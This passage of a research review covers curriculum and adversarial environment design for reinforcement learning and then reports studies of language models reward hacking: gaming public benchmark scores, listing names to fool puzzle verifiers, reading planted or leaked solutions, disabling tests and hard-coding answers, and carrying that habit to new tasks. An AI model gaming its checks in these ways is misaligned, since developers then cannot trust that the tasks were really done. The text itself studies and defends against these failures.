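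Ranking by the median made staying put even more attractive. Suppose a weak character earns 1,000 points if it stays near the entrance. If it goes deeper, it has a 40 percent chance of earning 3,000 points and otherwise dies with 300. Going deeper earns more on average, because

$$0.4 \times 3{,}000 + 0.6 \times 300 = 1{,}380$$

But most of these games end with 300 points, so the median is only 300. A team that wants the highest median score does better by keeping the character near the entrance.

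Some entries also exploited the median by quitting once they reached a certain score. The evaluation had a time limit, and extra points in a game already above the median do not raise it. Quitting was the most common ending for both the second-best hand-coded program (44 percent of games) and the best entry with a neural network (46 percent).

Characters that stay near the entrance instead of exploring can run out of food, and Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the large number that fainted from hunger. The winning entry's median score was 5,300, which they describe as only just above a beginner's.

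### Which failures more levels can repair

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels makes the agent lose reward when it runs past it, so training can correct the agent. New dungeons don't provide this correction in NetHack, because the corridors and monsters change, but killing monsters still earns points and going deeper is still dangerous. If a weak character can expect a better score by staying near the entrance in a typical dungeon, the same will be true across the next thousand dungeons from the same generator. Testing on more of them only measures the advantage more accurately. To make descending worthwhile, the organisers would have had to change what earned points or how they combined the scores.

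Hambro and colleagues suggest that future competitions reward particular achievements. *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models, instead bases its scores on records of human games. It calculates how often players who reached a given dungeon level went on to win, and does the same for experience levels, which measure a character's strength. An agent's progress is the higher of its two results, from 0 percent at the start to 100 percent for winning.

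This reduces the reward for collecting points near the entrance, but an agent trained on it could exploit the credit for depth instead. Human players who reach a deep level have usually built up a character that can survive there. An agent could run down the stairs without fighting and get the credit just before it dies.

Researchers still use the score for training. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which studies language-model agents, the reward in NetHack is the change in score at each step. The paper uses *BALROG*'s measure as its main indicator of progress, noting that expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low. Reporting both the score and *BALROG*'s measure makes it easier to notice an agent that earns points without progressing, but it doesn't change what the agent learns to do.

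### Familiar games made easier

Ordinary Atari games have no level generator, so researchers have to change them in other ways. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game is running. For example, setting the numbers that control the cars in Freeway to the same value makes all the cars move at the same speed. The paper presents 50 variations of 16 games, some easier than the original.

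They trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on the original and changed games. They also trained new agents directly on each changed game. For comparison, at least three people practised each original game and then played both versions. The table shows the average scores.

| Game | What changed | PPO on the original | The same agents on the changed game | PPO trained on the changed game | People: original → changed |
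|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong | No barrels to avoid | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |
| Freeway | All cars move at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 → 22.4 |
| Freeway | All cars have one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Frostbite | The ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 |
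| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Pong | The opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Space Invaders | No shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |

The agents' scores fell in every changed game, while people's scores fell only in Boxing. Some of the agents' drops were less serious than others. In Frostbite, their score fell by only 15 percent, and it was already far below people's. In Pong, and in Freeway with all cars at one speed, the agents went from scoring much higher than people to scoring about the same. The human averages come from very few players, whose scores varied widely.

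The result in Pong resembles that of the CoinRun experiment. The opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can play well by following that paddle instead of the ball. When the opponent stood still, agents that relied on its paddle began to lose heavily. Agents trained against a motionless opponent averaged a score of 18.1, so the task itself was not too hard.

Delfosse and colleagues show why this kind of dependence is hard to notice in the original game. Researchers often use maps that highlight the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choice. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent seems to understand the game. Changing the opponent's behaviour reveals how the agent uses this information.

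In Donkey Kong and Kangaroo, agents trained directly on the easier versions also scored 0, so the original agents' zeros were not simply a failure to adapt to a change. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never learned to reach the end of the level because they had never received a reward for doing so. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a young kangaroo, but can also earn points by punching monkeys. With the monkeys gone, the agents seem to have lost their only source of points.

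Removing the monkeys exposed the problem, but training without them did not solve it, because an untrained agent almost never reached the young kangaroo by chance. Delfosse and colleagues propose increasing the reward for the rescue and reducing the reward for punching. They also built a version of Kangaroo without dangers in which the agent starts on a random floor, so some episodes begin closer to the goal.

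## Letting an adversary choose the environments

Langosco and colleagues could correct the CoinRun agents by moving a few coins because they already knew the shortcut. Designers who don't know the shortcut can vary more features and hope that some levels expose it, or have a program search for levels where the agent does badly. This program, called the adversary, usually runs during training so that it can find new weaknesses as the agent corrects old ones.

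### What random draws leave out

*PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) describes an agent that trained in grids with randomly placed obstacles. It then failed in Four Rooms, a simple layout in which long walls divide the grid into four, because it hadn't learned to walk around walls. The random generator could have produced Four Rooms, but was very unlikely to.

Placing blocks at random is very unlikely to produce a level like Four Rooms, which needs two long walls in the right places. If a generator places 50 blocks on random squares of a 13 by 13 grid, the chance that a given row becomes a wall with a single gap is about 1.6 in a million. Across all 13 rows and 13 columns, roughly one level in 24,000 contains such a wall. A level that exposes a shortcut can be just as rare, and it then has almost no effect on the average reward that training maximises.

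If the adversary looks only for levels where the agent earns as little as possible, the easiest way to make one in a maze is to wall off the goal. No policy earns anything in such a level, so the agent learns nothing from it.

### Regret in four mazes

Regret avoids this problem by comparing the agent's return with the best return possible in the same level:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V_\theta(\pi') - V_\theta(\pi)$$

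V_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. Suppose an agent has learned to run to the top-left corner, where the goal usually is. Reaching the goal after M steps earns 1 − 0.9 × M/250, and the episode ends after 250 steps.

| Level | Best possible return | Return from running to the corner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the corner, 50 steps away | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Goal elsewhere, 50 steps away | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
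| Goal elsewhere, 200 steps away | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Goal behind a solid wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's return has no reason to choose one of the last three levels over another. An adversary that maximises regret picks the level with the goal 50 steps away, which exposes the shortcut. Jaques and Dennis explain that it favours the easiest level that the agent still fails, because a quick solution earns a higher return than a slow one. Once the agent can solve that level, the adversary has to find a harder one.

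An agent that trains against this adversary should end up with a policy whose greatest regret in any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta)$$

This objective, minimax regret, can favour a different policy from the one with the best average over random draws. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with five levels. A reliable policy earns 75 in every level. Five other policies each earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which differs for each policy. Their average is 80, so plain randomisation favours a policy that fails in a fifth of the levels. Minimax regret favours the reliable policy, because its greatest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others in the level it fails.

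### PAIRED, step by step

In practice, nobody knows the best possible return in most environments. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second player. The agent that the designers want to train is the protagonist, and the second player is the antagonist. Training repeats these steps:

1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments, it chooses a square for the player, then one for the goal, then squares for up to 50 blocks.
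2. Both players play several episodes in that level.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary receives this estimate as its reward.
5. The antagonist also receives the estimated regret as its reward, and the protagonist receives minus that amount. All three then update their policies.

If the antagonist's best return is 0.82 and the protagonist averages 0.20, the adversary receives the difference, 0.62, as its reward. If the adversary walls off the goal, both players score 0 and the adversary's reward is also 0. It therefore gets a positive reward only if it builds a level that the antagonist can solve.

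Dennis and colleagues also tried training both players on the ordinary reward for reaching the goal, while still training the adversary on regret. Protagonists trained this way learned to solve longer mazes, probably because a player's regret also depends on how well the other player does. *JaxUED* (2024), a software library, also trains the players on ordinary reward.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist together can't increase regret. They acknowledge that training with several agents may never reach one. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021), which applies PAIRED to websites, adds that the adversary can't keep training the protagonist if the antagonist stops improving. A shortcut that the protagonist and antagonist have both learned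 could therefore persist. If both have learned to run to the corner, both score 0 when the goal is elsewhere, so the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret may be 0.82.

In tests on mazes designed by people, PAIRED did better than the other methods on the hardest layouts. Its agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and one called Maze in 18 percent. Agents trained with plain randomisation solved neither, and agents whose adversary simply minimised their reward solved Labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and never solved Maze. These percentages come from only 50 trials per maze, ten for each of five training runs.

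The results also depended on how the adversary built its mazes. In another version, it went through the grid square by square and could block every one. Agents solved mazes with an average path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version above. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary produced mostly impossible mazes, which gave neither the agents nor the adversary anything to learn from.

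### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritised level replay selects levels from random draws instead of training an adversary to build them. It scores the levels it draws and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. At each training step, it either draws new levels or replays some from the buffer. If a level that exposes a shortcut comes up once in 10,000 draws, plain randomisation uses it once, but replay can use it repeatedly until the agent learns to solve it.

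The original version, in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), scores a level by how badly the agent predicted its own return there, since large errors suggest the agent has more to learn. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), the method weights each stored level by 1 divided by its rank, so the fifth-ranked level gets a fifth of the weight of the top one. It also favours levels it hasn't replayed for a long time.

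*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) connected replay to PAIRED's theory. In its method, robust replay, the agent learns only from replayed levels, and newly drawn levels are used only to find ones worth keeping. With this change, the agent has a minimax regret policy if training reaches equilibrium.

Replay can only keep levels that the random generator produces. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore added small random edits to the replayed levels. Its method, ACCEL, starts from empty rooms, adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, and keeps the edited level if its estimated regret is high. This assumes that similar levels usually have similar regret. If they do, editing one useful level produces many more, and the mazes gradually become more complex.

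Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the agents in mazes of 51 by 51 squares, much larger than any in training. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 53 percent and those trained with robust replay solved 25 percent, while those trained with PAIRED or plain randomisation failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping a wall on their left until they reached the goal. This rule is simple and repetitive, but it does solve mazes whose walls are all connected.

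On a simulated two-legged walker, ACCEL reached nearly 75 percent of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as robust replay. Plain randomisation also did badly. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that, because so many random terrains are too hard, agents may learn only to avoid the penalty of 100 for falling over, and never try to walk. Plain randomisation may therefore encourage a trivial behaviour that easier levels would have helped the agent to overcome.

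### Testing regret on wrong goals

These results concern skill, but an agent can get better at navigating mazes and still pursue the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether regret-based training also corrects the goal.

Under ideal conditions, training an agent to minimise its maximum regret provably limits its regret in every level. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has a regret of 0 everywhere. A policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, however rare. Plain randomisation limits only the average loss, so a policy that fails in a few rare levels could lose all its reward if those levels became common after training. The proof covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen.

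The experiments used the same three tasks as the tests of plain randomisation: the cheese in the corner, the cheese on a dish, and the keys and chests. The share of levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at zero and 100 percent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared plain randomisation with robust replay and ACCEL, each with two measures of regret. One subtracted the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it had achieved there. The other used the best possible return, which an algorithm calculated exactly.

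In most cases, the regret-based methods found the revealing levels and used them much more often than random draws would have. In the corner task, plain randomisation needed about 10 percent of levels to be revealing, whereas every regret-based method succeeded with 1 percent and some with less. ACCEL with exact regret did very well in all three tasks, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing. But exact regret requires a program that can already solve every level, so this result mainly shows the potential benefit of better regret estimates.

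The methods had more trouble as revealing levels became rarer, because they could only keep the levels they found. ACCEL's edits in the main experiments didn't help, since they never turned an ordinary level into a revealing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could make this change, ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal even if the original generator produced no revealing levels. Designers who don't know the shortcut therefore need edits that can change the feature it depends on, such as the position of the cheese.

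The worst failure was in the keys and chests task, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomisation. The revealing levels have 3 chests instead of 10, so the agent is unlikely to earn a high return in them by chance. If three chests are within reach but the agent has never opened more than one, the estimate compares the agent's current performance with one chest instead of three. The estimated regret can then be zero even though the agent is missing two thirds of the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's edits made this worse by giving the method more freedom to follow misleading estimates.

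### Estimates that reward the wrong levels

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue that poor regret estimates are a general problem. They used a simulated robot that uses distance sensors to steer around obstacles towards a goal. They collected 2,500 levels that a trained agent had attempted, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and compared each level's success rate with its estimated regret.

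One common estimate of regret subtracts the agent's prediction of its own return from its highest return so far. This estimate rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret should fall as the agent succeeds more often. Another estimate, based on how far returns exceeded the agent's predictions, was so noisy that it often gave high scores to levels the agent had already mastered. As a result, much of the training was on levels from which the agent had little left to learn. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicted its returns badly because it could sense so little of each level. If so, the problem may be less severe for Abdel Sadek and colleagues' estimate, which uses measured returns instead of predictions.

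The idea of regret itself held up well. When Rutherford and colleagues used only solvable levels and scored each by its failure rate, which is close to true regret, the agents became much more robust. This isn't possible in most environments, so they propose a different score. If p is the agent's success rate in a level, its "learnability" is

$$p(1-p)$$

A level's learnability is highest when the agent's success rate, p, is 0.5, because the agent sometimes succeeds but still has a lot to gain. The method tries the agent on thousands of random levels and stores the most learnable ones. Each training batch typically draws half its levels from this store and half from new random levels. On the robot task, the method did about as well as others on average, but better on the levels where each method's agents did worst. It also outperformed plain randomisation and replay in three further settings.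 However, it needs many extra trial runs, and the learnability score applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the environment.

Learnability may be less suitable for finding shortcuts. The table compares it with regret for a solvable level in which success earns 1.

| Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
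| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An agent that always runs to the corner has a success rate near zero when the cheese is elsewhere. Its regret in those levels is almost as high as possible, but its learnability is lower than in a level it already solves nine times out of ten. Learnability gives no weight to levels the agent never solves, since many of them may be impossible, so choosing levels this way can also leave out the ones that would correct a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied learnability as a way to correct wrong goals.

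### No regret in a paying loop

All these methods calculate regret from the proxy reward. In the earlier reward loop, going round for ever was worth 9.46 and finishing was worth 3.66, so an agent that loops has a regret of 0 and an agent that finishes has a regret of 5.80. Maximising regret therefore gives the adversary no incentive to change the looping agent's levels, but it rewards the adversary for giving the finishing agent more levels with a loop.

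The search can therefore make a rare loop more dangerous. Under plain randomisation, the agent may never discover a loop that only 1 level in 1,000 contains. In PAIRED, once the antagonist discovers the loop, the adversary earns 5.80 each time it builds one that the protagonist ignores. The protagonist then trains far more often on levels where looping increases reward.

Defects in a simulator can cause the same problem. The simulated runner's trick earned 20 within a narrow band of floor stiffness and 0 outside it, while ordinary running always earned 10. Plain randomisation favoured running because the band was rare, but minimax regret ignores how rare it is. If the runner can't detect the stiffness and uses the trick with probability p, its regret is

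$$10(1-p) \text{ inside the band}, \qquad 10p \text{ outside it}$$

The larger of these is smallest at p = 0.5, so a runner with a minimax regret policy would use the trick half the time. Plain randomisation would have removed the trick.

The mouse's case is different because the reward for reaching the cheese is correct. The adversary only has to find levels where going to the corner doesn't earn that reward, and regret-based training on those levels can then correct what the mouse learned. This kind of training can't fix a reward that is itself wrong.

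### When the players faced different forces

PAIRED's own reward can also fail because the adversary trains on an estimate of regret. Dharna and colleagues report that the developers of PAIRED tried it on a simulated robot learning to move. The adversary changed the resistance of a joint during each episode instead of building a level in advance. Training failed. The adversary appeared to tell the two players apart, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist.

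This increased the difference between the players' returns, and so the adversary's reward, without finding a weakness in the protagonist. PAIRED avoids unsolvable levels only because both players face the same level and both score 0 if it is impossible. If the protagonist faces an impossible task while the antagonist faces an easy one, the estimated regret is at its maximum.

Dharna and colleagues didn't fully establish how the adversary told the players apart. They suggest that the players may have begun to move differently, so that the adversary could tell from the robot's state which of them was in control. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise. The researchers describe this as collusion, but the antagonist need not have signalled its identity deliberately.

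In Dennis and colleagues' robot experiment, the adversary applied extra turning forces to the joints of a one-legged hopper. It observed only the time step, not the robot's state, so both players received the same forces. This restriction also meant that the adversary couldn't wait until the robot was off balance before pushing it. The resulting policies coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained against an adversary that simply minimised reward, but the experiment didn't include a comparison with plain randomisation.

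## Randomised tasks and tests in language-model training

When a language model learns to write code, solve mathematics problems or use software tools, its environment consists mainly of tasks and a verifier that grades the answers. Developers can set new tasks or grade old ones with new tests. As with mazes, the aim is to stop rewarding answers reached by luck or from memory. How well this works depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts, and whether new tasks or tests would lead it to reject them.

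### How much a passed test proves

Suppose a model has to write a program that decides whether a number is prime. The verifier runs the program on one number, which is equally likely to be prime or not. A program that always answers "no" passes half the time. If the verifier instead uses ten independently chosen numbers and requires ten correct answers, the same program passes with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

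or about once in a thousand.

The extra tests also strengthen the incentive to attempt the task. Suppose the model's genuine attempts produce a correct program 10 percent of the time, and a program that does no better than a coin toss the rest of the time. With one test, genuine attempts pass 55 percent of the time and the constant answer passes 50 percent, so the reward hardly distinguishes them. With ten tests, genuine attempts pass about 10 percent of the time and the constant answer passes about 0.1 percent.

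This only works if the tests are balanced. If 90 percent of the test numbers are not prime, always answering "no" passes all ten tests 35 percent of the time, and it would take 66 tests to reduce that to 0.1 percent. The scoring method also matters, because if the reward is the share of tests passed, a constant answer averages 0.5 on balanced tests however many there are.

A model can also memorise tests that never change. Suppose it gets the same task repeatedly and can see the ten numbers but not the expected answers. If the reward is the share of tests passed, changing one answer at a time would reveal all ten within 11 attempts. The model could then write a program that contains those ten answers and can't recognise any other prime. Training is less orderly than this, but it reinforces higher-scoring guesses and so moves towards the same list.

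Hiding the test inputs makes it harder to build a list of stored answers, and drawing fresh inputs for every attempt makes such a list useless. But fresh inputs require a verifier that can work out correct answers that nobody has checked by hand. This is easy for prime numbers, because a slow but reliable program can supply the answers. It is much harder for repairing a fault in a large piece of software, where developers may have only the tests written for the original repair.

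### Gains that disappear on other tasks

Hidden tests also help measure how much of an improvement is real. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes agents that repeatedly rewrote a program to raise its score. Some worked on KernelBench, where the programs run on graphics processors, and others on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. The agents could use only a public set of evaluations, while the researchers also scored each program on a separate set. The study covered three frontier models and thousands of trajectories.

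In 73.8 percent of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8 percent on ALE-Bench, the public score improved but the score on the separate set did not. The share of such cases rose with more optimisation, from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

The study counts all these cases as reward hacking, a broad use of the term. A program tuned too closely to the public examples would count, even if the agent had tried to write one that was generally fast. The figures therefore measure how unreliable the public score became, but not how often agents exploited a flaw in it.

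They also don't show how well hidden tests work as a defence, because the separate set was used only to measure the agents, not to reward them. The study's remedy was to have the agent criticise its own work, either at random times or after a sudden jump in the score. This lowered the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench, and in some settings it made the problem worse.

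### Renaming the trains after the answer

The evidence is better for changing the names in a task while keeping its logic the same. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used generated puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a rule that explains the difference. The rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can avoid looking for the rule by listing the eastbound trains by name. A verifier will accept this list if it checks only whether the answer sorts these particular trains correctly.

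Helff and colleagues' method, isomorphic perturbation testing, grades each answer twice. The first check uses the original puzzle T. For the second, the verifier gives every train and car a new name but keeps all their properties, which produces an equivalent puzzle T′. The rule about red cars still works in T′, but a list of the old names fails. The method counts an answer H as a shortcut if

$$H \text{ passes on } T \quad\text{and}\quad H \text{ fails on } T'$$

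The verifier has to rename the trains after the model answers, so that the answer cannot depend on the random draw of names. If it renamed them before the model read the puzzle, the model could list the new names and pass, just as an agent can exploit a loop whenever it sees one.

Helff and colleagues tested models on 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty, with one attempt per puzzle. The table shows some of the results, and its second column gives the share of the 250 hardest puzzles for which the model found a real rule.

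| Model | Hardest puzzles solved | Shortcuts in the 500 easier puzzles | Shortcuts in the 500 harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0 | 0 |
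| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary check would have accepted about 77 percent of GPT-5 Nano's answers to the hardest puzzles, although only 3 percent contained a real rule.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained by reinforcement learning against a verifier. All the shortcuts did come from such models, but the conclusion needs qualifying because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, GPT-5 Nano alone produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts, and two OLMo-3 models that had this training produced none. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13. Failing at the task doesn't seem to be enough to produce the shortcut, since GPT-4o solved hardly any of the hardest puzzles and never resorted to a list.

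They also suggest that models may spend extra computation on finding shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini's shortcuts rose from 0 at low effort to 83 at high effort, but it also solved about 250 more puzzles, so most of the benefit came from finding real rules.

The most informative experiment compared two training runs. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model and lasted about 500 steps, differing only in the verifier that issued the reward. In the run rewarded by the ordinary check, the score from that check and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed-puzzle score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run rewarded on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

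Since nothing else differed, this is good evidence that the change of verifier prevented the shortcut. But the evidence covers only one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model. Renaming also requires developers to know which features of a task shouldn't matter. Renaming a train is safe, but renaming the functions in a large program could break other software that calls them.

### Harder tasks make exploits more attractive

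A program that generates tasks can usually adjust their difficulty. The train puzzles have 20 levels, and a developer could move a model up a level whenever it succeeds often enough, much as automatic domain randomisation widened the ranges for the robot hand. This keeps the tasks informative, but it also changes how much reward an exploit earns relative to real work.

Suppose a genuine attempt succeeds with probability s, and an exploit earns the same reward with probability e. The exploit pays better when

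$$e > s$$

Making the task harder lowers s but often leaves e unchanged. For example, if e is 0.3, using the exploit lowers the reward of a model that solves 90 percent of the easy tasks but triples the reward of one that solves 10 percent of the hard tasks.

GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, can strengthen this effect. If 15 genuine attempts fail and the sixteenth uses an exploit, the update reinforces only the exploit.

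Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured how difficulty affects hacking in models that had already finished training. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds a small imitation file system to a collection of text games. They planted opportunities to cheat in the file system, such as a file containing the solution, so software can record with certainty whether a model uses one. Other studies usually need people or another language model to judge this from the transcript.

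The difficulty experiment tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding-tile 15-puzzle. Each game had five levels, made harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more, and each model played ten games at every level. For most of the models and games, hacking became more common as difficulty increased. With only ten games per condition, the rate for any one level is imprecise, but the same trend appeared in quite different puzzles. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise reports that models which don't hack standard tasks may hack harder versions.

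In Roth and colleagues' games, telling the models not to hack made them hack less often but didn't stop them entirely. In another experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. A model that had used the hidden solution once almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model now knew where to find the answer.

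### Flaws that are the same in every task

New tasks and tests don't help when the flaw is in the setup they share. If every task comes with a copy of its solution, or if the model can change the test that grades it, the same trick works whatever the task is about.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report how often this happened in a training run on several kinds of office and programming work. One part of the training, CodeWorld, had about 3,100 tasks in which the model had to add a feature to existing software. The environments still contained copies of the reference solutions. In an early run, the model exploited these copies in 12.33 percent of its CodeWorld attempts, and those attempts made up 42.84 percent of the ones that earned reward.

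The difference between these percentages fits the point about difficulty. When the researchers screened the tasks by having a model try each one eight times, it failed every attempt on about 83 percent of them. Genuine successes were therefore scarce, so a moderate amount of copying could supply a large part of the reward.

The method for choosing tasks may have made this worse. Zhang and colleagues favour tasks that the model solves about a quarter of the time, so that occasional success becomes reliable. Under their formula, a task that the model solves in two attempts out of eight is about 90 times as likely to be chosen as one it always solves. This is sensible when the successes are real, but if both came from a leaked solution, the model would get more practice at finding leaks. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether this happened. They removed the leaks they had identified and protected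 the test files, but don't report how often the model hacked after these changes.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two large models of that name, describes how the developers removed leftover files and later versions of the software that could reveal a solution, and blocked internet access. They then had a separate agent search the environments for remaining ways to cheat. It found many that they hadn't seen in training and that their cleaning had missed. They closed these and ran the agent again, repeating this until it could no longer find a working exploit.

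The developers continued cleaning during training, because a model that is still learning may find something the searching agent missed. They regularly examined the model's attempts, and on many of the programming tasks a grader set the reward to zero when it confirmed that the model had used a leaked answer. According to their logs, confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent of attempts.

This figure is low, but it includes only the hacks that Xiaomi's own system detected, and there was no comparison run without the cleaning. The figure is also disputed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, cites a post by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, which claims in its title that two thirds of MiMo-V2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. If those are the tasks used in these training runs, the searching agent missed many of the leaks.

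*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes a similar method of alternating attack and repair, but first moves the verifier out of the model's reach. Only the files the task asks for go to a separate workspace for grading, so the model can't tamper with anything else the verifier uses. One model then looks for ways to earn reward without doing the task, and another repairs the verifier. The attacker may read the verifier's code, which lets a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might discover without it. The procedure made attacks less successful, and most legitimate solutions still passed.

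Some flaws lie in the verifier's judgement rather than in the environment, as with the model judges that accepted empty answers. *Gaia2* (2026) reports one from training an agent to search for information. The agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the model judge to approve wrong answers. The developers solved this by adding a general style check to the verifier, without changing the tasks.

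In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared several verifiers during training. The researchers periodically had GPT-4o grade the model's answers to 1,000 training questions as an independent check. When the verifier was a small model they had fine-tuned for grading, the training reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 rounds of training. This didn't happen with a rule-based verifier, or with the small model before its fine-tuning.

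Varying the training environment can improve a model's skill even when it doesn't remove a flaw. *MiMo-V2.6* also varied the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. During training, the model's average success rate with three harnesses it hadn't trained on rose from about 50 to 66 percent. The gap between these and the training harnesses also narrowed, which suggests that the model was learning more than how to use particular harnesses. A second run with only one harness would have shown how much of the improvement came from the variety.

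### A cheating habit in a new environment

Developers train a model in many environments, so a flaw in one might teach it to cheat in the others. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test. It can solve the problem or change the files so that a wrong answer passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The researchers also calculated, but didn't use in training, the true reward, which is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem.

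The researchers trained eight models on 4,000 different problems. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then repeated the training, but first had the models imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2 percent that passed by cheating. After this imitation stage, several models that had previously resisted learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in more than 96 percent of its answers in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after imitating the same solutions. Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage kept cheating near zero and produced the highest true reward of all the remedies they tried.

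To see whether the habit carried over, Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. They showed each model up to three tests per task and kept the rest hidden. An ordinary mistake can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so they had another language model judge whether each program had copied the expected answers. Its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with those of human judges.

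The table shows the share of programs judged to be cheating, among those that passed the visible tests.

| Model | Before training | After training on the arithmetic game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

For the third model, Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3 percent after the imitation stage and 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

In the arithmetic game the models had mostly learned to disable the test, but in HumanEval they hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the reward, not just one technique. The change of method supports this, although both environments involve short Python programs with visible tests, so the tendency only had to transfer between similar tasks.

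How readily reward hacking carries over to new flaws depends partly on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 programming problems whose verifiers have 26 kinds of flaw. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples that exploited 13 of the flaws, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35 percent. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen's rate fell below 5 percent.

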